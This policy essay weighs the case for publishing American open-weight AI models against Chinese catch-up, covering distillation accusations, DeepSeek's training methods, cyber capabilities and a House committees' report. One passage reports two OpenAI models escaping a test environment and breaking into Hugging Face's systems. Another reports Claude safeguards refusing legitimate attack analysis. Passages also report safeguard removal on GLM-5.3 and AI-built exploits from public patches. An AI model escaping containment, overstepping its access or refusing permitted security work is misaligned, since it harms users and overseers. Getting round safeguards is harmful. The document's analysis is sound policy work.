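Some people expect the lag to last or grow. Pukar Hamal, who runs the security company SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacked the most advanced chips and the vast amounts of data needed for a competitive frontier model. He said this three weeks before Kimi K3 came out, so the second half of the claim looks doubtful. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert suggested that closed laboratories might pull ahead by training directly on their users' feedback, which developers don't get when people run their models on their own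 computers. He thinks the long-term result depends more on money than on ability, because companies need revenue to pay for the next model.

Mozilla's figures, by contrast, suggest that open-weight models are catching up. The length of task they can complete has been doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. Doubleword's first forecast is a good reason not to rely on that projection. New chip controls could also slow the development of Chinese models, as they already seem to have done with Z.ai's GLM-5.5.

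### What a few months are worth

The value of a delay depends on how quickly people can use a new model. An army that takes years to bring a system into service gains little from getting the model four months sooner. Hackers and defenders can use a better model on the day they get it, so AISI treats the lag in hacking ability as time for defenders to prepare.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisations given early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. By late August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which the paper says is, like Mythos Preview, good at building whole attacks on its own. The defenders therefore had a head start of four to five months. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which benefits if people see its cautious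 release as a success and its competitor's as reckless. But if Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, the defenders would have had no head start.

Restricting Mythos was still delaying attackers in June, because open-weight models had not caught up at hacking. In CAISI's evaluation, Mythos Preview scored 57% on the test with flaws in Chrome, while GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model for hacking, scored 21%. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, was therefore premature in arguing that month that open-weight models had closed the gap and the restriction no longer kept such abilities from attackers. The argument was much stronger two months later, when GLM-5.3 came out.

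After a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix, the developer has to release it, and users have to install it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested how dangerous this delay can be. Firefox's developers often publish a fix in the browser's code before the update reaches users, and a hacker can study the fix to work out what was wrong. GLM-5.3 did this for six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Using the resulting exploits, an attacker could read files and steal saved passwords when a user loaded a malicious page.

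A head start can create new risks when it ends. Defenders with a strong model find thousands of flaws and publish the fixes, and each published fix can help an attacker target machines that don't have it yet. The head start most helps organisations that can update their software within days. A hospital that updates once a year might benefit little or even end up worse off.

The months since GLM-5.3's release suggest that defenders' head start was too short. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes "Black October", a wave of critical flaws that became public that month, and cites reports that emergency responders were under strain. He saw the strain as a sign that the system was working, but expected the number of new flaws to take a long time to level off. It isn't clear how many of the flaws people found using open-weight models, closed models or neither.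 Still, if defenders were so busy six months after Mythos Preview, a few more months would have helped.

Z.ai seems to have accepted some of this reasoning. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August the company said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Meanwhile, it worked on the model's safeguards and gave selected security partners early access. Two weeks is very little time to repair anything. Fasano and colleagues later used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts. The early access was probably more useful than the safeguards, which anyone with the weights can remove.

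## Whether DeepSeek and Qwen show that China needs no theft

The lag shows how soon Chinese laboratories match American models, but not how they do it. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many people called it a Sputnik moment for American AI, according to Just Security. R1 was about as good at mathematics as OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek was giving it away. R1 and Alibaba's Qwen models seemed to show that China didn't need to steal American models, and that American companies gained little by keeping theirs closed. That argument is about American releases, but people have also used the accusations that followed to argue for restricting Chinese ones.

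The conclusion could mean any of these:

- DeepSeek and Alibaba took nothing from closed American models.
- They may have taken something, but could have managed without it.
- Chinese laboratories will need nothing from closed American models to reach the next level of ability.

The last claim should matter most to a company deciding whether to publish its newest model, but nearly all the evidence is about models that already exist. It also concerns distillation much more than copied weights. DeepSeek could have depended on American models without committing theft in the strict sense.

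### How DeepSeek built V3

R1 is DeepSeek's V3 model with further training, so most of the work went into V3, which came out in December 2024. In the company's own tests, V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains how the company achieved this with unusually little computing power.

DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. Most of its layers contain 256 blocks of weights, called experts, and the model selects eight of them for each token. One additional expert runs on every token. The largest Llama 3.1 model uses all of its 405 billion weights on every token, about eleven times as many as V3.

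Mixture-of-experts models tend to overuse a few experts, so the chips holding the others sit idle. The usual remedy is to penalise the imbalance during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a small adjustable number that affects how often the model selects it. After each training step, the software lowered the number for overused experts and raised it for underused ones.

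The engineers also reduced the memory V3 needs. To write the next word, a model keeps a record of every earlier token in the conversation. V3 compresses this record to a little over 500 numbers per token in each layer. By a rough calculation, an ordinary design of the same dimensions would need about 33,000.

DeepSeek also saved computing time by doing much of the calculation with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process than the usual 16-bit ones but less precise. To limit the errors, it scaled small groups of numbers separately and added up the results at higher precision. It trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, chips made for the Chinese market with slower connections between them. To reduce the time lost to those connections, it arranged the work so that most of the data moved between chips while they were calculating.

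None of this looks like the work of a company that had just copied someone else's model. But much of it built on published research. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the basic design of nearly all language models, in 2017, and also did important early work on experts. Meta researchers had published a version of another V3 technique, training the model to predict more than one token at a time. The compressed memory and the particular arrangement of experts came from DeepSeek's own earlier papers. American companies could not have kept DeepSeek from using their published ideas by withholding weights, only by not publishing the papers.

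### What the $5.6 million leaves out

The most quoted figure about V3 is its training cost of $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says the figure covers only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. A competitor building such a company would also have to pay salaries and, unless it rented chips, buy them.

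R1's additional training cost $294,000, calculated the same way, according to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). That figure excludes the cost of V3 and of failed experiments. The company first tried its training method on smaller models, which didn't improve meaningfully, and it tried and abandoned two other techniques.

DeepSeek's reported cost is still impressive. RAND put the cost of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at $78 million. If better methods halve the cost of a given level of performance every eight months, matching GPT-4 should have cost about $13 million by December 2024. DeepSeek reported less than half of that for a better model. The RAND and DeepSeek figures may not cover the same things, but they suggest that DeepSeek was somewhat ahead of a fast trend, not that it had made computing power unimportant.

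### How R1 learned to reason

OpenAI's o1 works through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI hides most of that reasoning from users. Some people suspected that DeepSeek had obtained that hidden reasoning and used it to develop R1. The best evidence against this is R1-Zero, an experimental version that DeepSeek trained without worked solutions.

DeepSeek gave the model questions with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. For each question the model made 16 attempts, and a program rewarded those that reached the right answer in the right format. The training then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

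advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, so nobody has to show the model worked solutions.

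Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on an American high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check and correct its own work. But its answers also mixed Chinese and English and were hard to read, so DeepSeek built R1 with several more stages of training. These used about 800,000 examples, of which roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems that an earlier version of R1 had solved correctly. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition, compared with 79.2% for o1.

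A sceptic could reply that V3 had already learned from OpenAI's models before this training began. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this may have happened indirectly, because some of the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by those models. DeepSeek denies deliberately adding OpenAI's output during the last phase of pre-training. That denial is narrow, but anyone who trains on the public web now has the same problem of OpenAI's output appearing in the data.

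DeepSeek therefore ran a control, giving the same training to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model. Alibaba had released it in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, so it could not have copied reasoning from o1. After the training, it scored 22.3% on a mathematics test on which GPT-4o and Alibaba's own tuned version both scored below 10%.

This is good evidence that the method, which other researchers have since built on, works without o1's reasoning. But it doesn't show that DeepSeek used nothing from OpenAI to train R1, because the company hasn't published its training data.

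### Qwen

DeepSeek built four of the six small models it released alongside R1 on Qwen models and the other two on Llama. Alibaba's 2025 technical report on Qwen3 describes pre-training on about 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as DeepSeek-V3 had. Qwen3's tokens included a great deal of text generated by earlier Qwen models.

Alibaba may also have less reason to distil. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, from the newsletter Interconnected (unrelated to Lambert's Interconnects), argues that independent laboratories distil because they lack good data. Laboratories inside big technology companies can use data from the company's other businesses. That would make Alibaba a better example than DeepSeek of a laboratory that doesn't depend on distillation. Anthropic's accusation of February 2026 didn't name Alibaba, but the American agencies' accusation in September did.

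### The accusations

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* recounts that around the release of R1, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of tricking its service into revealing o1's hidden reasoning. Just Security reports that in February 2026 OpenAI told the House China committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' answers.

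Anthropic made a more detailed accusation the same month. The token estimates in the table below assume 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the range Lambert used.

| Laboratory | Exchanges alleged | Estimated tokens | What the exchanges targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive ones |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | Agents, tool use, coding, computer vision |
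| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | Coding agents, tool use |

DeepSeek, the best-known company in the table, has by far the smallest numbers. Lambert thinks 150,000 exchanges are too few to have more than a negligible effect on its next model, and guesses that a small team was experimenting. He takes the other two campaigns more seriously. Olmo 3, an open model he helped build, used about 20 billion tokens of this kind of data, so the data MiniMax collected could have made a real difference.

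CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) blurs this distinction. It argues that even if one divides the tokens among the three companies, each share exceeds R1's whole set of training examples "by orders of magnitude". That set was about 6.4 billion tokens by Epoch AI's estimate, or 4.3 billion by the counts in *DeepSeek-R1*, so an equal share would be roughly ten or twenty times as large. But the shares were far from equal, and DeepSeek's was probably smaller than that set.

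Anthropic says it identified the laboratories with high confidence from internet addresses and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Claims this specific would be embarrassing to get wrong, which is some reason to believe them. But Anthropic's post contains no account records or logs, so outsiders have to take the claims and the numbers on trust. Anthropic also uses them to argue that Chinese progress doesn't discredit the chip controls it supports.

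Beijing has an interest too, because it wants credit for Chinese engineering. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the accusations as a way for Washington to align its agencies and Congress behind a common agenda. That may describe the politics fairly, but it is irrelevant to whether anyone used fraudulent accounts.

### Kimi K3

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot of using large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). He also said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models, the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reports in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. A White House official added that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, which Nvidia's chief executive disputed (Stan,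 2026, *White House*).

Researchers objected that there was no evidence for the distillation claim, and some pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). China rejected the accusation and said its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*).

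Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, denied that Kimi K3 was distilled from Fable. Xia wrote that Fable had come out on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, and sarcastically suggested that Moonshot deserved a Guinness World Record for researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days.

The joke is good, but the argument is weaker, because nobody needs to distil a model from scratch. Moonshot could have pre-trained Kimi K3 months earlier and used Fable's answers only at the end. DeepSeek's training runs for R1-Zero and R1 took less than twelve days in total, so adding this step within 15 days would have been hurried but possible. The starting date is also doubtful. Lawfare reported in October that the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June, and that they returned on 1 July. If Fable 5 was one of them, Moonshot could have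 used it before the withdrawal.

Xia's dates make it unlikely that Fable accounts for most of Kimi K3's abilities. Earlier Claude models may have contributed more, given the 3.4 million exchanges Anthropic had already alleged. On the public evidence, Moonshot probably distilled Claude models at some point, but it is unproven that Fable 5 made much difference to Kimi K3.

### How much distillation adds

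Nobody outside the Chinese laboratories can directly measure how much their models gained from distillation. According to CNAS, that would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming than on abstract puzzles, but one would expect this whether the laboratories had distilled programming skills or simply worked harder on skills that customers pay for.

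Smaller experiments give mixed results. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small Llama model with 3 billion weights on worked solutions from commercial GPT, Claude and Gemini models. The figures are the percentage of problems the Llama model solved.

| Training | School arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4 | 11.3 |
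| Solutions from Gemini | 51.8 | 12.1 |
| Solutions from Claude | 53.6 | 16.3 |
| Solutions from GPT | 54.8 | 14.8 |

The gain in arithmetic is very large, but a model that starts below 1% probably hasn't learned how to set out an answer, so some of the gain may come from better formatting rather than better ability. On the harder problems, training on the solutions added one to five points over training on final answers alone. Moonshot's models start from a much higher level, and it isn't obvious which column is the better guide to them.

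Distillation can also make a model worse. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that training Qwen models on ordinary chat answers from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 made them less capable, even though the answers came from stronger models. To benefit from distillation, a laboratory has to choose the right questions and fit the answers to its own model. Lambert calls this a research problem and suspects that Chinese laboratories have become good at it.

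The strongest evidence that distillation works comes from DeepSeek. It trained one copy of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights by trial and error, as it had trained R1-Zero, and another on R1's worked solutions. The second copy did significantly better on every benchmark. Laboratories elsewhere routinely distill their own models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) notes, for example, that Google used a larger model to teach Gemma 3. But DeepSeek's student model was about a twentieth of the size of its teacher, and DeepSeek had access to all of the teacher's reasoning. Moonshot, by contrast, has a very large model of its own and sees only part of Claude's reasoning, unless it can trick Claude into revealing more.

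There is also indirect evidence. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* describes Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 on extracting the reasoning of leading models, some of which discuss how to avoid detection. CNAS argues that companies in such a competitive market would not run distillation campaigns if they weren't worthwhile. This is reasonable, but it shows only that the benefit exceeded the cost, and paying for answers is cheap compared with training a frontier model.

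Lambert thinks distillation helps, sometimes a great deal for a particular skill, but isn't a crucial factor in what the Chinese laboratories can do. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he writes that it is most useful in the stage where a model learns to imitate examples, which he thinks is also why some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude. He builds open models and is sympathetic to them, but his estimate fits the experiments better than Anthropic's claim that China's rapid advances depend "in significant part" on extracted capabilities. Anthropic could be right about MiniMax, but its own numbers don't support the claim for DeepSeek.

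### What leaks from a closed model

If the accusations are true, China's laboratories are less independent than R1 made them look, and critics of American releases can fairly say that some of the speed credited to Chinese engineering came from American models.

The same critic must then admit that closing the weights didn't stop distillation, since all the Claude models in Anthropic's complaint were closed. CNAS itself explains that distillation gets around all the protections American companies have paid for to secure their weights. It adds that once one Chinese laboratory has absorbed the gains, the others can distil that laboratory's models in turn. They can do so freely when the weights are public.

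A closed service has one advantage over a downloaded model for a Chinese laboratory, because distillation can require generating hundreds of billions of tokens, which takes a lot of computing power. The laboratory has to supply or rent the chips to run a downloaded model, but it uses Anthropic's when it queries Claude. Interconnects therefore describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute, and an easier one than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

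Still, if Anthropic had published Claude's weights, Moonshot would have gained more than it did from the leak. It could have started from a finished frontier model, without using fraudulent accounts.

People on both sides tend to use this evidence selectively. Defenders of open releases often say that DeepSeek succeeded on its own and that closed models leak anyway, but the more its success depended on leaks, the less it achieved alone. Their opponents say that Chinese laboratories depend on American models and that keeping weights closed protects the American lead, but the second claim is weaker if those laboratories have been relying on closed models.

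For a company deciding whether to publish a model today, it matters little how much of Chinese laboratories' progress comes from distillation and how much from their own research, because the lag is the same either way. The split does matter to a government that hopes to stop distillation, because it determines how much longer the lag would become. If Lambert is right, stopping distillation would not lengthen it by much.

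### The next level

Distillation may not be enough for a laboratory to overtake the leaders. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, laboratories with little computing power can copy the leaders' innovations or train on their outputs, but both mainly help them catch up. To overtake, they would have to improve algorithms and data faster than the leaders do. This does not always hold. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from unreleased versions of Opus.

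The kind of training that produced R1 is also harder to copy from another model. The model has to make its own attempts, thousands at a time, and generating them uses most of the computing power. Another model's answers can give it a good start or be used to grade its attempts, but they can't replace those attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* similarly concludes that going further may still require stronger base models and more of this training. To improve further, Chinese laboratories therefore probably need chips more than they need Claude's answers, though R1's success on 512 H800s doesn't show how many chips they need.

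American companies could also stop selling access to their best models. Anthropic has already limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, and a laboratory has to query a model to distil it. If such restrictions became normal, China would have to develop the next generation of models itself or steal the weights, and theft would be more valuable than it is now. The claim that China will need no theft is therefore strongest while American companies keep selling access to their best models.

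### Whether both replies can be true

People who defend American open releases often say both that China would steal the models anyway and that China doesn't need to. Both can be true, because a country that can build something may still steal it. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists and still copied the American bomb. China also has many organisations, so DeepSeek may build its own models while an intelligence agency tries to steal Anthropic's.

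The replies support each other when they are offered as alternatives. If China will get the ability either by theft or by its own development, withholding the weights achieves little, and a defender of open release doesn't have to know which it will be.

The difficulty is with the evidence. A strong Chinese model is evidence that China can build such models, but only to the extent that theft doesn't explain it. Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose that before R1 someone thought there was a 50% chance that DeepSeek could build such a model by itself, and separately a 50% chance that it had stolen what it needed. Either would be enough to produce R1. There was then a 75% chance of seeing R1, and once it appears, the chance that DeepSeek could build it alone rises to

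0.5 / 0.75 ≈ 67%.

If it then turns out that DeepSeek stole what it needed, the estimated chance that it could have built R1 alone falls back to 50%, because the theft would have produced R1 either way. R1's appearance also raises the chance of theft to 67%, and proof that DeepSeek could build the model alone brings the chance of theft back to 50%.

If China was downloading everything every night, as Andreessen assumed, then R1 is weak evidence of Chinese independence, and he can't offer it as proof. DeepSeek's papers are better evidence, but anyone who relies on them should expect Chinese laboratories to take fewer risks to steal what they can nearly build themselves.

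The reply about DeepSeek and Qwen also overlaps with the reply about theft, so their effects can't just be added together. The sooner China could match a model without theft, the less time a theft would save it. The reply about theft therefore adds less if the reply about DeepSeek and Qwen is strong.

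## The reply that closing American models leaves the field to China

The last premise of the argument against American releases is that the delay is worth more than the benefits of publishing. Defenders of open weights often answer that if American developers stop publishing, companies and governments will build on Chinese models, and China will gain influence, revenue and perhaps a way into other countries' systems. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules penalising open weights would cede leadership in open models to other countries. Just Security describes the contest as one over whether the United States remains the platform on which the rest of the world builds. The companies that signed the letter published by Microsoft, many of which would profit from open models, want people to judge American leadership by how widely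 an open ecosystem spreads rather than by one frontier model.

Closing American models does this harm only if American developers publish less, users turn to Chinese models, those users come to depend on them, and China can exploit that dependence. The evidence is good for the first two steps and fairly thin for the last two.

### Who uses Chinese models

American developers have already retreated from open-weight releases without any ban. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the leading laboratories keep even their older models closed, and that the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in the latest independent ranking that two House committees reviewed. Amazon's Ergo, released eleven days after the committees reported, may rank higher.

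Many users have turned to Chinese models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones for the first time in 2025. The House committees reported that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on the leading site over the year before their report. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, counted more than 100,000 models built from Alibaba's Qwen, the largest family of derived models on Hugging Face.

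Downloads are a crude measure, because software can fetch the same file many times and one company can serve millions of customers from a single copy. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) therefore urges policymakers to study which models people deploy. The House committees did some of this for three American companies.

| Company | Chinese models | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised versions of Qwen | About 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summaries of about 250,000 support cases and calls a day |
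| Anysphere | A base model from Moonshot | Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding product |
| DoorDash | 25 model families | Various, each costing at least $5,000 in computing and operation |

Airbnb and Anysphere have put Chinese models at the centre of important products. DoorDash's number is less impressive than it looks, since 25 families at $5,000 each could total as little as $125,000, though the true figure may be much higher. The committees called the three companies illustrative, so their cases don't show how common such use is.

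Governments use Chinese models too. Singapore's national AI programme and the city of Rio de Janeiro both built recent models on Qwen. But according to consensusdrift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an index of national AI efforts tracks 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions, and the models behind them include Meta's Llama and France's Mistral as well as Qwen. Some governments are training their own models from scratch.

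It is harder to say how much of this happened because American companies stopped publishing weights, since Chinese models were getting much better at the same time. Brookings expects people to adopt the best models whatever country they come from, and the House committees found that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance were driving adoption. On that view, an American release wins users only if it is good and cheap, and a mediocre one would not persuade Airbnb to switch from Qwen.

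Some customers do care which country a model comes from, though. Li Zixuan, a director at Zhipu, said in an interview cited by Cheung and Wang that the company has to publish its weights to get into the American market, because people there won't accept its online service. If customers distrust a Chinese service but will run a Chinese model on their own machines, many would presumably choose an American open model of equal quality at the same price.

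Customers abroad also have reasons to distrust American suppliers. In June 2026, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised access without borders, and Rio published its Qwen-based model a day later. Lawfare treats both announcements as responses to the American decision. The decision may explain the timing and the advertising, but a model like GLM-5.2 takes longer than a day to train. The withdrawn models were also closed. The episode is evidence that customers want a model no government can take away, and an American open-weight model would meet that demand too.

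A company may turn to a Chinese model because closed American models refuse the work, not because of price. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with Claude models, but their safeguards treated analysing an attack like carrying one out. It then used a version of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, that Nvidia had compressed.

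### From use to dependence

In the foreword to their report, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen argue that models are harder to remove, because people can rename them and build them into other products without disclosing where they came from. Composer 2 is a good example, since its Chinese base became public only after an independent developer identified it.

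A model may be harder to find than a radio mast, but it is usually much easier to replace. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash told the committees it could take up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but that it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately. A six-month replacement is a nuisance for a delivery company, but a far smaller task than a national programme to rebuild telephone networks.

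A downloaded model also keeps working if its maker turns hostile. Beijing can't switch off the copies of Qwen on Airbnb's American servers, and if Alibaba changes its terms for new versions, Airbnb can keep using the old one. The Chinese scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, whose work Cheung and Wang summarise, make the same argument. They say that the provider of a foreign closed model can cut off its users at any time, and that only having the weights removes this danger. They are explaining why China should want open models at home, but their reasoning also applies to an American or Brazilian company that has downloaded a Chinese one.

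The protection weakens as the model ages. A company using a year-old Qwen might find that its competitors had something much better, and it would then need a new model. If Alibaba had stopped publishing its models and American companies had never resumed publishing theirs, the company might have to pay for a closed service or accept Alibaba's terms. The main danger is therefore having no alternative supplier later, and American releases would reduce that danger even if few people switched to them today.

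Poorer countries may become more dependent than Airbnb. Lawfare compares open weights to the cheap telecommunications equipment that Chinese companies once supplied to Ethiopia. Ethiopia needed years and a rival supplier, also Chinese, to recover some bargaining power. Lawfare argues that models are useless without the technology around them. A government that adopts a free Chinese model and buys Chinese data centres, chips and maintenance to run it could find the whole system hard to replace, though the model would be the easiest part to change.

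Zhang also expects countries that accept Chinese models to "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them. He is a law professor describing what he hopes will happen. Singapore has used Qwen for its national programme, but that doesn't establish whether it will prefer Chinese rules.

### What China could gain from it

Chinese developers will probably earn some revenue from their free models. BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, explains that they hope the models will bring in customers for their cloud and support services. But Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had paid no Chinese developer. Airbnb runs its models on an American provider's infrastructure, so its payments presumably go to that provider. The committees also report that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses.

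Some Chinese open-weight models now have licences that require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. This could bring in revenue from the biggest companies, but it is weak evidence of a plan by Beijing, since Meta's licence for Llama 2 had a similar clause for companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

Luong describes another benefit, a loop in which wide adoption helps developers improve their models, which then attract more users. The loop probably works less well for downloaded models than for online services. Alibaba, for example, can study the Qwen variants that people publish, but it learns little from the ones that Airbnb keeps private.

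A security foothold would be more serious. The committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. In a product like Cursor, such a flaw could spread into a lot of software. The finding doesn't show that anyone planted the weakness, and a company can test for it before using the model. The committees accept that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

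Other warnings are about misuse and have little to do with dependence. CNAS (2026) reports that one DeepSeek model never refused when CAISI asked it for help with hacking or online scams. The House chairmen call South Korea an early warning because an attacker breached several of its banks in autumn 2026 using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attacker only needed to download the tool and the model, so the banks would have been just as exposed if every South Korean company had used American models.

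### The House committees' report

The two committees opened their inquiry in April 2026 and released their report on 20 November. They asked the three companies for documents, including internal evaluations, and received briefings from them. They also received classified briefings and held private meetings with federal agencies, industry and academics. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees examined where the Chinese models came from, how they were trained, and whether American strategy keeps companies from having to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

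They reached five findings:

1. Chinese open-weight models are already in wide use across the American economy, and much of that use is hard to track.
2. Cost, customisation and performance drive adoption, and the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance.
3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and American firms help supply the training data.
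4. China publishes weights as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, and has begun to charge for what it gave away.
5. The risks are growing as the models become more capable, and ordinary tests may miss differences in their behaviour.

The evidence for the first two claims is solid. The claim about extraction is probably too strong, for the same reasons that Anthropic's version of it is. CEPA reports that the signatories of the Microsoft letter objected to treating distillation as theft at all. Some of the committees' own evidence describes purchases rather than theft. They cite a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms sell Chinese laboratories about $500 million of training data a year.

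To show that the risks are growing, the chairmen write that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Their example, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, caught up with Mythos Preview after about five months, which isn't much less than six. Their evidence about safeguards is better. For an estimated $4,400, someone could reduce the share of harmful requests that the model refused from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent.

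The committees' 12 recommendations include a national effort to build American open-weight models, a standard for tracing where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. The committees would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow exceptions, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically, share information about threats, and penalize those who extract abilities from American models.

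### Can America publish and protect at once?

The chairmen want to stop Chinese laboratories from learning from closed American models, and they also want Americans to publish models that those laboratories could download outright. If an American open model were strong enough to compete with Kimi, Moonshot and the Chinese military could get it as easily as Airbnb could.

These aims are compatible as long as the American model is about as good as the best Chinese one. Someone choosing a model to download will compare it with Kimi or Qwen, not with Claude Fable, which they can't download. An American open model about as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro would give customers an alternative while saving China little or no time. One as good as the best closed model would probably attract more users, but it would also give Chinese developers a more capable model than any they had built.

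Many customers need much less than a frontier model for tasks like summarising support calls, and Airbnb would probably be content with a good American model from last year. OpenAI or Anthropic could publish such a model and give up almost none of its lead, unless the model was unusually good at something like hacking.

The reply therefore supports publishing American models that roughly match the Chinese ones, but it gives American companies little reason to publish their best. It is also a stronger argument against a general ban than against one company's decision to withhold a model, because a ban on every American release could leave users with mostly Chinese models, while a single withheld model changes their options very little.

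Keeping American open models at the Chinese level gets harder if the crackdown on distillation works. If stopping distillation lengthened China's lag from three months to five, an American company that kept publishing its models three months after launch would release each one two months before China could match it, instead of just as China caught up. The chairmen could avoid this by tying American releases to what China has actually achieved, but the American open models would then improve more slowly, and so would the products built on them.

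The case for releasing American models also depends on how much distillation has helped China. If the chairmen are right that China owes much of its progress to extraction, a successful crackdown would make Chinese models less attractive and an American alternative less urgent. But if Chinese engineers would do nearly as well without it, protecting American models won't remove the competition, and the United States has more reason to release some of them.

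### Beijing's debate about its own releases

Chinese officials would benefit from foreign dependence on Chinese models, so their behaviour is a useful test of whether open releases create it. In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Cheung and Wang report that officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as national security offences.

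One option was to restrict foreign downloads of the weights but let foreigners keep using the models as online services. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that the ministry was also worried about Western buyers acquiring China's advanced technology and startups. Restricting downloads would make sense for a government that wanted power over its foreign users, because it can cut off an online service but can't take back downloaded weights. The plan would also drive away users if Li is right that Americans won't accept Zhipu's service. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that people in the industry warned regulators about lost adoption abroad.

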